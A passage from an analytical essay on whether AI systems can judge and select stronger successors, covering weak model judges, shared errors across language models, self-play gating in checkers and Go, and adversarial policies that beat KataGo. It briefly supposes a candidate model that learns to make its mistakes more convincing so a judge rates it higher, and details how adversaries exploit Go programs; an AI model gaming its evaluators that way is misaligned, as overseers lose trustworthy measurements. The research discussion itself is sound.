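Proposition 1 requires every candidate to be right wherever the judge is right. Suppose instead that candidate C gets six of the judge's seven right answers and two of the other three, for a true score of 8. Candidate D gets all seven and the same two, for a true score of 9. The judge gives C 7 and D 8, so it ranks them correctly even though both are better than the judge.

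On yes/no questions, the judge ranks two candidates correctly whenever more of the better one's advantage comes from questions the judge answers correctly than from questions it gets wrong. If the advantage is spread evenly over all questions, a judge that is right 70% of the time measures only 40% of it, so a ten-point lead appears as four points. The measured lead still favors the better candidate, and more questions will make it clearer.

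Some evidence suggests that real models come close to meeting the requirement. Dorner and colleagues cite earlier work in which the better of two classifiers was mostly right wherever the worse one was. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, trained small and larger models on the correct answers to 15 language tasks. On average, the small models were right about 79% of the time, the larger ones about 86%, and at least one of the two about 89%. By those averages, the larger model also got right roughly 96% of what the smaller one did.

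Strong and weak judges' errors overlapped much less in the study of judge panels by Hossain and colleagues. Six leading models chose the better of two answers about 89% of the time, and five small open models did so about 66% of the time. The correlation between the two groups' errors was 0.07. It would have been about 0.49 if the leading models had failed only where the small ones also failed. At a correlation of 0.07, a leading model is wrong on about 9% of the items that a small model gets right and 14% of the items that the small model gets wrong. Some of these cases may be errors in the reference answers, but the overlap is far below what Proposition 1 requires.

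A pool of models shows the same thing. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that the best answered 90.5% of questions correctly, while at least one model was right on 98.4%. So some other model correctly answered most of the questions the best one missed, although with 14 others trying, a few of those answers must be lucky guesses.

If a candidate loses some of what the judge knows, the reversal therefore weakens and can disappear. This doesn't help a judge that compares candidates with itself, because it still gives its own answers full marks, but a developer can leave those marks out. Vossler and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, right/wrong marks from two judges on at least four candidates are enough to recover the true ranking, even if neither judge can be trusted to mark its own answers. However, each judge must do better than chance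 and have the same error rates for all the other candidates. The judge in the ten-question example meets neither condition, since it passes all of A's and B's wrong answers but only 7/8 of A's right answers and 7/9 of B's.

### Shared errors

The reversal also requires the candidates to make the same mistakes as the judge. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, but with more options, two wrong answers can differ. If A's and B's wrong answers never matched the judge's, then A, B and a perfect candidate would all score 7 in the example. The judge could not tell them apart, but it would not prefer the worse one. If wrong answers matched 60% of the time, A would average 8.2 and B 7.6, which is a smaller reversal.

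Sixty percent is a realistic rate of shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On a second set, with 349 models and usually nine wrong options, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

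Kim and colleagues graded models using another model's answers as the key. Each judge model overstated the accuracy of weaker models and understated that of stronger ones, as the ceiling argument predicts. This bias narrows the measured gap between weak and strong models, but it reverses their order only if it is larger than the real gap.

More capable models seem to share more errors. Kim and colleagues found this after accounting for company and model design. Goel and colleagues measured how much more often two models agree than independent models of the same accuracy would, counting different wrong answers as disagreement. They grouped 130 models by accuracy and found that more accurate models were more similar to models from other developers. Harder questions explained little of the trend.

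Later studies extend the finding to other tasks. On the Colombian law test, models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models estimated unknown quantities, and their errors on each item correlated at about 0.65 by outlier-resistant measures. Errors were not detectably more similar between models from the same family than between other models. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing them barely changed the result.

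*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even higher correlation of 0.77 among the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Forecasting inflates such figures, because two sensible forecasters who both give an event a 70% chance will make the same "error" if it doesn't happen, without sharing any false belief. The human figure, which comes from other studies, is inflated in the same way, so the comparison is more informative than the 0.77 itself.

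Models' errors overlap less when the models differ greatly in capability. In data from Hossain and colleagues, the average error correlation was 0.42 among leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models, but only 0.07 between leading and small models. The experiment doesn't identify the cause. If the pattern holds for successors, though, improving in small steps has a problem, because candidates only slightly better than the judge, and usually built from the same model, are the most likely to share its mistakes.

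### Judges that read the candidate's reasoning

In the ten-question example, the judge compares final answers without considering a candidate's reasons for disagreeing. The graders in the MMLU tests and in Kim and colleagues' study did the same. But a judge can change its mind after seeing an argument. A reader who would not have found a proof may still follow it and give up the wrong answer.

A judge that accepted every correct argument and rejected every incorrect one would have no ceiling on tasks where the arguments are short enough to read. Actual judges fall somewhere between that ideal and a judge that cannot see past its own level. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the written answers of 39 others on 8,707 hard questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Judges were already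 known to favour their own answers, and this result extends that self-preference to any model that makes similar mistakes. For example, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on the multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

However, when similarity was held constant, every judge also gave higher marks to more accurate models. Accuracy had a larger coefficient than similarity for the four largest judges, and a smaller one for the other five. These are correlations, and nobody has yet made a model less similar to a judge without changing the model's abilities, but the results don't fit a judge that rewards only agreement.

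False beliefs don't always ruin a judge's ranking either. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports that when models were given a false solution before grading answers to structured physics questions, their marks became much less accurate, but they still ranked the answers mostly as human markers did. Gemini's rank correlation with human markers was 0.84 with no solution and 0.74 with the false one. Claude's was 0.89 with a correct solution and 0.72 with the false one. Presumably a judge with the wrong result in mind can still give marks for method, which it can't do on a yes/no question.

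Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested 15 models as judges that read a full solution and reasoned about it before deciding whether it was right. The judges recognized correct solutions less often on hard problems, as the ceiling argument predicts. But when the candidates were stronger, the judges passed slightly more of their right answers and substantially more of their wrong ones. Direct tests of weaker judges on stronger models need separate treatment, but this pattern is evidence against the reversal, since a stronger candidate gets higher marks for both its right and wrong answers. The judge ranks the stronger candidate higher partly because its mistakes are harder to spot, so a candidate that had learned only to make its mistakes more convincing would also rise.

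## The view that outcomes identify the stronger system: self-play matches

The case for trusting outcomes over judgment is strongest in games, where the rules determine who won. A convincing mistake may impress a judge, but in Go it hurts a player's chances of winning as much as an obvious one. A program can therefore play a match against a candidate and adopt it if it wins enough games. This works even if neither the program nor its developers understand the candidate's moves.

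### Expecting a win without predicting the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, imagines the chess champion Garry Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their levels apart by watching. To guess either player's next move, he can only pick the move that looks best to him, so he makes the same guess for both. He can still expect Kasparov to win, and the result can prove him wrong. He compares this to being driven to the airport by a friend through an unfamiliar city, when he can predict that they will reach the airport without being able to predict any of the turns.

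The general rule is named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. According to *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in any domain too complicated for perfect play. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. As one reader objected, a person could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper, but this would take far too long, so the principle has to assume a time limit. It can also fail in very simple games such as noughts and crosses, where everyone may already know the best play.

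Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses a thought experiment to separate predicting moves from predicting results. Suppose you play Deep Blue and, in every position, write down how likely it is to make each possible move. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using your probabilities. Your predictions for the next move are identical for both players, but you should expect RandomBlue to do much worse. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something you missed and your chances of winning have fallen, whereas the same move from RandomBlue has probably improved them. A judge who graded single moves by its own idea of good chess would mark both players down equally, but could distinguish them by their results over a few games.

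Vinge's principle explains how someone can reasonably expect a stronger player to win, but not how to find out which player is stronger. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that we know about Kasparov from his track record. Knowing how a player is designed can also help. Yudkowsky notes in *Vingean reflection* that Deep Blue's programmers knew how it searched for moves, which gave them good reason to believe that it would try to win and reason effectively. But they couldn't tell from its design whether it was better than Kasparov. Deep Blue lost its first match against him in 1996 and won the second in 1997.

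A self-improving system might have to approve a successor by reasoning alone, before running it. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call this Vingean reflection in a paper whose abstract appears in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015). Because the system can't predict its successor's actions in detail, it has to reason about them abstractly. Fallenstein and Soares review models in which the system does this with formal proofs, but they doubt that real systems would rely on proofs for everything.

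*MIRI Technical Research Agenda* describes a problem for these models. Results in logic from the 1930s imply that a sufficiently powerful formal system is inconsistent if it accepts an argument that its own reasoning is sound. Such a system therefore can't consistently infer that its successor's reasoning is sound from the premises that the successor reasons as it does and that its own reasoning is sound.

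A match avoids the problem because the program runs the successor before accepting it. In checkers or Go this is harmless, since a bad successor can only lose some games. Fallenstein and Soares consider successors far more intelligent than people, and a trial run of one could do serious damage.

### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an IBM researcher, was already using game results to choose between versions of a program in the 1950s. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes his program, which looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach. The score was a weighted sum of 16 board features, drawn from a list of 38, plus a separate term for being ahead in pieces. To improve, the program had to find better features and weights.

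Samuel noticed that the program could measure its performance only with the scoring formula it was trying to improve. He got around this problem by using look-ahead. A crude formula becomes more reliable several moves later, when one side may have won a piece, so the program compared its score for a position with the score it got by looking further ahead. It then adjusted the formula's weights to bring the first score closer to the second.

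Game results provided another check. During self-play, the program played as both Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its formula after every move, while Beta kept the same formula for the whole game. If Alpha won, Beta adopted Alpha's current formula. If Beta won, Alpha received a black mark, and after three black marks the program set the largest weight in Alpha's formula to zero. This drastic change was meant to move Alpha away from a formula that small adjustments could no longer improve.

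One game is very little evidence, since a new formula that won only 45% of its games against the old one would still replace it 45% of the time. In the first 28 games, Alpha won 16 and lost 12, including five of the last seven, and Samuel called the learning "quite erratic". He then made several changes, including requiring a majority of wins before Beta adopted Alpha's formula. Over the next 28 games, Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6. Samuel thought the learning was much more stable but warned that the two sets of figures were not strictly comparable. Beta adopted new formulas less often in the second series, partly because a programming error had disabled adoption for some of the games.

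The results also weren't entirely independent of judgment. Samuel's program stopped unfinished games after 70 moves and decided who was ahead from the final position. Samuel had fixed the rule that having more pieces is good. If he had reversed it, the program would have learned to give its pieces away, and would have kept getting better at it. Even so, he concluded that a computer could learn to play better checkers than its programmer in 8 to 10 hours of playing time.

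### AlphaGo Zero's gate

Nearly sixty years later, DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that started from random play and learned without any human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe it in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network that takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win.

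Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which explore possible continuations from the current position. The network guides this search towards moves that it rates highly and that still look good as the search goes deeper. The search usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. Training then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities are closer to the search's choices and its estimate of who will win is closer to the actual result. The improved network makes the next search stronger.

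Every 1,000 training steps, a new version of the network played 400 games against the best version so far, with both sides using the full search. If it won more than 55% of them, it became the new champion and began generating the training games. Otherwise, the old champion kept generating them while training continued. This is gating, in which a program accepts a new version only if it beats the current one in a match of set length. DeepMind set the threshold above 50% "to avoid selecting on noise alone".

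Testing candidates added only about 6% to the number of games played. AlphaGo Zero's first run lasted three days and 700,000 training steps, which makes 700 candidates and 280,000 test games, compared with 4.9 million training games over the same period. At the end of the run, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. It predicted both professional players' moves and the winners of professional games more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero defeated it within 24 hours of starting to train. A judge who graded the two by their agreement with experts would have chosen the weaker player. AlphaGo Zero also came to prefer some corner sequences that Go players had not known. An expert might well have marked these as mistakes, but the games showed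 that a program using them could win.

### The arithmetic of a 400-game match

A candidate needs at least 221 wins to win more than 55% of 400 games. If it is exactly as strong as the champion and the games are independent, it should win about 200, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 10. Since 221 is about two standard deviations above that, such a candidate would pass about 2% of the time, or nearly 3% if 220 wins were enough. The calculation is simple because AlphaGo Zero's Go games always end in a win or a loss, whereas chess also has draws.

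An Elo rating is a number for each player, fitted so that differences in rating predict win rates. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than another's, its expected share of wins is 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). A lead of 35 points corresponds to winning 55% of games, and a lead of 200 points to winning about 76%.

| Candidate's true win rate | Elo lead | Chance of passing with more than 220 wins | Chance of passing with at least 200 wins |
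|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | −35 | under 0.01% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 0 | 2% | 52% |
| 52% | 14 | 11% | 80% |
| 55% | 35 | 48% | 98% |
| 60% | 70 | 98% | over 99.9% |

The 55% gate rejects about nine in ten candidates that would win 52% of their games, although those candidates are real improvements. This does little harm in AlphaGo Zero because training continues from the latest network, whether or not it passed. A 52% win rate is a lead of about 14 Elo points. After three such gains, a candidate leads the champion by 42 points and passes about 64% of the time.

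Wrong acceptances also do little harm. If all 700 candidates in the first run had been exactly as strong as the champion, about 14 would have passed by luck, but replacing a champion with its equal does not make the system weaker. A clearly weaker candidate almost never passes. When a judge wrongly accepts a candidate, however, nothing limits how much worse that candidate may be.

Larger leads are easier to detect in a match, which is its greatest advantage. A candidate that wins 55% of its games needs about 400 games for a 97% chance of winning more than half of them. A candidate 200 Elo points ahead has about a 99% chance of winning more than half of only 20 games. A larger capability lead may instead make the decision harder for a judge.

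Small, reliable gains can add up to a large one. If ten successors each gain 35 points over the version before, the last is 350 points stronger than the original and should beat it in about 88% of games. This calculation assumes that one number can describe each player's strength, so it ignores cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The ratings matched at least one of AlphaGo Zero's results well. After a longer run of 40 days, it was rated 5,185, compared with 4,858 for AlphaGo Master, an earlier version that had won 60 online games in a row against top professionals. With that lead, it would be expected to win 87 of 100 games, and it won 89, even though the ratings came from games at five seconds a move and the match allowed two hours.

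### What the program's own judgment still does

AlphaGo Zero relies on its network's judgment throughout its search because it can't play every possible continuation to the end. The network guides which moves the search explores and estimates who is winning in the resulting positions. The search then combines many of these estimates.

The network with search is far stronger than the network alone. When the network from the 40-day run played the move it rated most likely, without search, its Elo rating was 3,055, slightly below the first published version of AlphaGo. With search, its rating was 5,185. Taken literally, the 2,130-point gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000, though no test could confirm a rate that low.

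This lends some support to the view that good work is easier to recognize than to produce. The same network that picks a mediocre move without search can help find an excellent one when it is used to evaluate the positions each move leads to. Samuel relied on the same effect in 1959. But the search also inherits the network's errors. If the network consistently overrates a certain kind of position, the search will favor moves that lead to such positions, and evaluating more of them won't necessarily expose the mistake.

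Game results expose errors in the network's estimates. Let *v* be the network's estimate for a position, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, and let *z* be the actual result, −1 or +1. One part of training reduces the squared error (*z* − *v*)². Suppose the network gives a type of position +0.6, which corresponds to winning 80% of the time, but the player in that position wins only 30% of the games. The average result is then 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and training pulls the estimate down towards that value. Later searches tend to avoid those positions, and the network learns from the searches to stop suggesting the moves that lead there.

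DeepMind similarly used actual results to check AlphaGo Zero's decisions to resign. To save computing time, the program resigned games that it evaluated as clearly lost, so its own judgment replaced a played-out result. In 10% of the training games, DeepMind turned resignation off and had the program play to the end, which showed how often it would have resigned a game it could have won. The program set its resignation threshold to keep such mistakes below 5%.

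### AlphaZero and training without a gate

DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, played chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) explains that AlphaZero keeps a single network and updates it continually. It always uses the latest version to generate the next training games, without testing whether that version would beat an earlier one.

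AlphaZero won 60 of 100 Go games against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. An equally strong player would win at least 60 about 3% of the time. A later version of the paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), reports a 61% win rate in a new match.

The two programs differed in more than the gate. AlphaZero used twice as many positions in each training step, which should have helped it. But AlphaGo Zero learned from eight rotated and reflected copies of every position, and AlphaZero did not. So we can't tell from the matches whether removing the gate made training better or worse. They show that a program can reach the same level without a gate, and Silver and colleagues report that repeated training runs gave similar results.

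Later open-source programs used looser gates or none. KataGo, a Go program, originally had a lower bar than AlphaGo Zero's: a candidate only had to do at least as well as the current network. Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project modelled on AlphaZero, switched to accepting every new network. As the last column of the table shows, an even-score gate over 400 games lets through most small improvements and about half of the candidates that are equally strong, but stops nearly all of those that are clearly worse.

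Removing the gate ended AlphaZero's matches between whole networks, but the program did not start selecting successors by its own judgment. Every training game still finished with a result under the rules, and that result trained the network's estimates. If an update makes the network misjudge a position, the games that follow will produce results that contradict its estimate, and later updates will correct the error.

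The gate tested whether a new network was better than an earlier one, which AlphaZero's training games can't do. In those games, the same network plays both sides, so it always wins half of them, however strong it is. The games can still show which positions tend to win. But without a gate, nothing in the training process guarantees that each version is at least as good as the one before. DeepMind therefore ran separate matches between versions to measure progress, and it relied on matches against other programs for its claims about AlphaZero's strength.

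Those matches also show how draws affect ratings. In 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. If each draw counts as half a win, AlphaZero scored 57.45%, a lead of only about 52 Elo points. A gate in chess would need to count draws in a similar way, because AlphaZero won almost every decisive game but would have failed a rule requiring outright wins in 55% of all games.

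### Why games suit this method

Samuel chose checkers partly because it has a definite goal and known rules, and he observed that many economically important problems lack such rules. Go has the same advantages, but its usual scoring rules don't give a well-defined result if a game ends before the players have settled who controls which parts of the board. Human players normally continue until they agree on this. For training, DeepMind instead used a scoring method that a program can apply to any final position, and it ended every game after at most 722 moves.

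Self-play matches depend on fast, inexpensive games as much as on clear results. AlphaGo Zero took about 0.4 seconds per move, so a 200-move game lasted less than a minute and a half, and many games could run at once. If each game had taken a month or cost a million dollars, playing 400 games to test every candidate would have been impractical. With only 20 games, a developer could still recognize a candidate 200 Elo points ahead but would have little chance of identifying one 35 points ahead.

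Two players can also repeat a game from the same starting position as often as they like, swapping sides so that neither benefits from moving first. Repetition is only useful if the games differ, because if two programs always make the same move in the same position, 400 games between them are no more informative than one. In its test matches, AlphaGo Zero always chose the move its search ranked highest, but the search used randomly rotated or reflected versions of the board, which introduced some variation. For matches against a version of Stockfish with a fixed library of openings, DeepMind added a little randomness to AlphaZero's first moves. This made the games more varied, but AlphaZero lost some extra games as a result.

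Finally, the players' only goal in these matches is to win, so the results measure almost exactly what the players are meant to do. A program that gets better at beating the current champion may still have weaknesses that a different opponent could exploit. Most tests of AI systems only approximate what developers want, so whether AI research can supply outcomes that measure improvement as well as a Go match does is a separate question.

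## What match results miss

Even when every game is decided correctly, a match measures only how two players do against each other. Treating the winner as the better player in general assumes that strength is transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. AlphaGo Zero's gate depended on this assumption because it tested each candidate only against the current champion. The assumption fails completely in rock-paper-scissors and to some degree in more serious games.

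### Three players and no best one

Suppose A beats B in 70% of games, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 70%. An Elo fit chooses ratings so that each player's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. If everyone plays one game against each opponent, every player averages 0.7 + 0.3 = 1 win. Equal ratings predict 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 win, so all three players get the same rating. Elo then predicts an even match for every pair, which is off by 20 percentage points however many games they play.

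Suppose A is the champion and candidates have to pass AlphaGo Zero's gate. C wins about 280 of its 400 games against A and becomes champion. B then beats C by the same margin, and A beats B by that margin too, so A is champion again after three promotions. A 70% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 147 Elo points, so a developer who added up the three leads would report a gain of about 440 points when there had been none.

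*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proves that Elo ratings can reproduce a set of win rates only if the leads around every such loop of three add up to zero. It also points out that a player's rating rises if someone adds copies of an opponent it beats. In the example, adding one identical copy of C puts B about 70 points above A, although A still beats B 70% of the time.

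Three real Go programs, two early variants of AlphaGo and an older program called Zen, formed a cycle in which each tended to beat one of the others and lose to the other. Elo ratings predicted the wrong winner in two of the three pairings. An extended rating, which adds two numbers to describe each player's style, predicted all three winners.

| Pairing | First player's actual win rate | Elo prediction | Extended rating's prediction |
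|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo with value network v. AlphaGo with policy network | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| AlphaGo with policy network v. Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen v. AlphaGo with value network | 60% | 42% | 55% |

The extended rating predicts results better, but it can't be used to pick the best of the three, because there isn't one. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) shows that any two-player game of this kind splits into a transitive part, which a single rating can describe, and a cyclic part, which it can't. Self-play reliably improves players in the transitive part, but in the cyclic part a player can get better against one opponent while getting worse against another. A developer also can't rule out a cycle from the players seen so far. For example, someone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper was better.

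### Where cycles are common

If cycles were rare among strong players, a gate would become more trustworthy as the system improved. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel et al., 2020) argues that games people enjoy have roughly this property. The paper compares such a game to a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the variety of styles that beat one another in cycles. The shape is narrow at the bottom, because there are few ways to lose to everybody, and widest at medium skill. It narrows again at high skill because few styles can counter the strongest strategies.

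The proof that long cycles exist constructs players that use their opening moves to encode an identification number. Each player reads its opponent's number, then looks up in a table which of them is supposed to win. The designer can fill in the table with any pattern of wins and losses, including one enormous cycle. Go has room for about 1,000 bits of this signalling, so it contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Nobody plays like this, so the proof doesn't show that a training program will run into such cycles.

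The empirical evidence comes from nine games. For most of them, the researchers sampled roughly 1,000 programs, varying how deeply the programs searched and including some that tried to lose. The spinning-top shape appeared in all nine games, but not in Blotto, a game about dividing forces between battlefields, which theorists study but few people play for fun. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same shape in more than 10,000 games of Chinese chess from an online platform, with the strongest cycles at middle ratings.

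*On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) is even more optimistic. It describes real-world games as transitive but not additive. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, Elo predicts that A beats C about 84% of the time, but the true figure might be 60%. Elo would then predict results poorly, but A would still be the best player and a gate would still pick it.

But hardly any of the programs or people in these samples had trained specifically to beat one opponent, and a player that had could create a cycle that the samples don't show. Czarnecki and colleagues themselves warn that a learning algorithm asked only to beat a given opponent may find a very weak strategy that does it.

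### Playing against the past

The obvious remedy is to test each candidate against earlier champions as well as the latest one. In the three-player example, once C has replaced A, B would have to play both. It would win 70% of its games against C and 30% against A, and its 50% average would be too low to pass the gate.

Fictitious self-play applies the same idea to training by having a program play against an even mixture of all its past versions. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the idealized method converges to play that no opponent can exploit. Czarnecki and colleagues found that training against a small pool of opponents still led to cycles. When the pool was above a critical size, which varied by game, training reached the strongest strategy in almost all their experiments. Nobody can calculate that size in advance for a game like Go.

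An average over an even mixture of opponents can also hide a serious weakness. If a program beats 99 past versions 80% of the time and always loses to the hundredth, its average is still above 79%. DeepMind addressed this in AlphaStar, its program for the real-time strategy game StarCraft II, where cycles are common. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe a league in which a program plays most often against the opponents it beats least often. An opponent's share of the games is proportional to (1 − *x*)^*p*, where *x* is the program's win rate against it and *p* sets how strongly the choice favours hard opponents. With *p* = 1, an opponent the program beats 30% of the time gets 14 times as many games as one it beats 95% of the time.

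The league trained twelve programs at once: three main agents (one for each of StarCraft's races), three main exploiters and six league exploiters. The main agents spent 35% of their games on self-play, 50% on past players chosen by difficulty, and the rest mainly on past exploiters and old rivals they could no longer beat. The main exploiters trained only to beat the main agents, while the league exploiters looked for strategies that no player in the league could handle. The nine exploiters were therefore there to expose weaknesses, and DeepMind did not need them to be good all-round players.

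After 44 days of training, which produced almost 900 saved players, AlphaStar's main agents ranked above 99.8% of ranked human players. In a smaller experiment, plain self-play also produced a high Elo rating, but its win rate against whichever past version beat it most often averaged only 46%, compared with about 70% for the other methods. AlphaStar's human opponents did not know whom they were playing, so, as Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge, the ranking doesn't show how it would have done against people who could study it and try again.

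Later work supports training against a wider range of opponents, though in small games. In *ShuttleArena* (2026), a simulated badminton player that trained only against recent versions stopped improving after about 3 million steps, while one that also trained against older versions improved until 5 or 6 million. *GARIP* (2026) measured weaknesses by training a new opponent against a finished player. The new opponent won 79% of the time in Connect Four, where plain self-play cycled, and 25% of the time in a game where self-play stabilized. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) describes an application to language models called Digital Red Queen, in which a language model writes small programs that compete to survive in a simulated computer, and each new program faces all the previous winners.

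### A Go program that loses to a bad player

All these methods draw their opponents from the system's own history or from rivals trained alongside it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, showed how much a Go program's own training could miss. They trained an adversary solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its replies, but in the games it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

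The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules that KataGo had trained with. Wang and colleagues then blocked this tactic and trained a second adversary with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Even at 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games.

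Both adversaries lost to human amateurs. This makes a cycle, because the adversaries beat KataGo and KataGo beats amateurs and professionals. Wang and colleagues present this as evidence against the claim that games become more transitive as players get stronger. That seems right about programs people call superhuman, but it doesn't refute the spinning top model. KataGo may be far above every human and still far below perfect play, where the model predicts fewer cycles.

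The second adversary wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method from game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

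A 97.3% win rate corresponds to a lead of more than 600 Elo points. AlphaGo Zero's gate would therefore have replaced KataGo, a superhuman player, with this adversary, which amateurs can beat. Ordinary self-play is unlikely to produce such a candidate, but a self-improving system that searches widely for anything that passes its gate might, even though every game result would be correct.

### Attempts to remove the weakness

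KataGo's developer responded by starting a small fraction of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions with these rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new adversaries against later versions of KataGo and against two defences of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One defence alternated between training an attacker and training the defender for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

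| Defence | Attack | Positions the defender examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | New "gift" trick, no ring | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
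| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine-round defence is the most instructive because it comes closest to testing against past opponents. The final defender beat all eight earlier attackers, so a test against every known opponent would have shown steady progress, but it still lost to attackers it had not faced. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary from the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the defender at every stage resisted all previous attacks but not new ones.

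The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker won 4% of games when the defender examined 4,096 positions per move, compared with 81% at 512. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power, and they suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as the defence. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that uses less computing power and searches for situations an agent mishandles without training an opponent.

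Newer network designs have helped only partly. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *ResTNet*, add transformer layers to a Go network to help it take better account of the whole board. Tseng and colleagues describe a hybrid of this kind as more robust but still vulnerable. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still cites KataGo's exploitability as a reason to want proofs of correct play. It also mentions that ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program, often misplayed ladders, a pattern taught to beginners.

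### Why self-play did not find it

Game results correct a program's misjudgments only in positions that its games reach. If KataGo's network wrongly rates a large ring of stones as safe, the copy playing the other side uses the same estimate, which gives it no reason to attack. The ring survives, the result seems to confirm the estimate, and training leaves the mistake in place. The two players share the error, just as a judge and a candidate can. An impartial referee can't correct it because neither player makes the moves that would expose it.

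Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the most likely cause, because the weakness remained after the change of network and also appears in other programs trained this way. The rarity of some situations also matters. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explained that the "gift" trick depends on a rule against repeating positions that makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions. The network had apparently learned to ignore the rule in the shape where the rule decides the game.

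But missing games can't be the whole explanation. KataGo kept losing to new kinds of ring even after training on many examples of old ones, while a person who understands the trick can easily defend against all of them. KataGo seems to have learned the particular shapes without learning what they have in common.

### Better against whom

Which of two players is better can depend on how long they think, as it did for the nine-round defender and its separately trained attacker. It can also depend on the opponent. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports that card-game programs closely matched head to head were 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them, although the researchers ran that test only once for each defence.

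Tests without opponents have a similar problem, because the designer decides which tasks to include and how much each one counts. When Balduzzi and colleagues reweighted results on a set of Atari games so that redundant games no longer counted extra, human players tied with the best programs, which had appeared well ahead.

KataGo is still stronger than any human who plays ordinary Go against it, and a successor that reliably beats KataGo and a wide range of other players would very probably be better still. Match results rank systems relative to the opponents and conditions tested, which is enough for a developer who wants higher performance under similar conditions. A developer who expects the system to face determined adversaries also has to train opponents against each candidate, and if their attacks fail, that shows only that this much effort was not enough to beat it. In both cases,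 someone has to judge which opponents and conditions matter before testing begins.

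## Do language models judge better than they produce?

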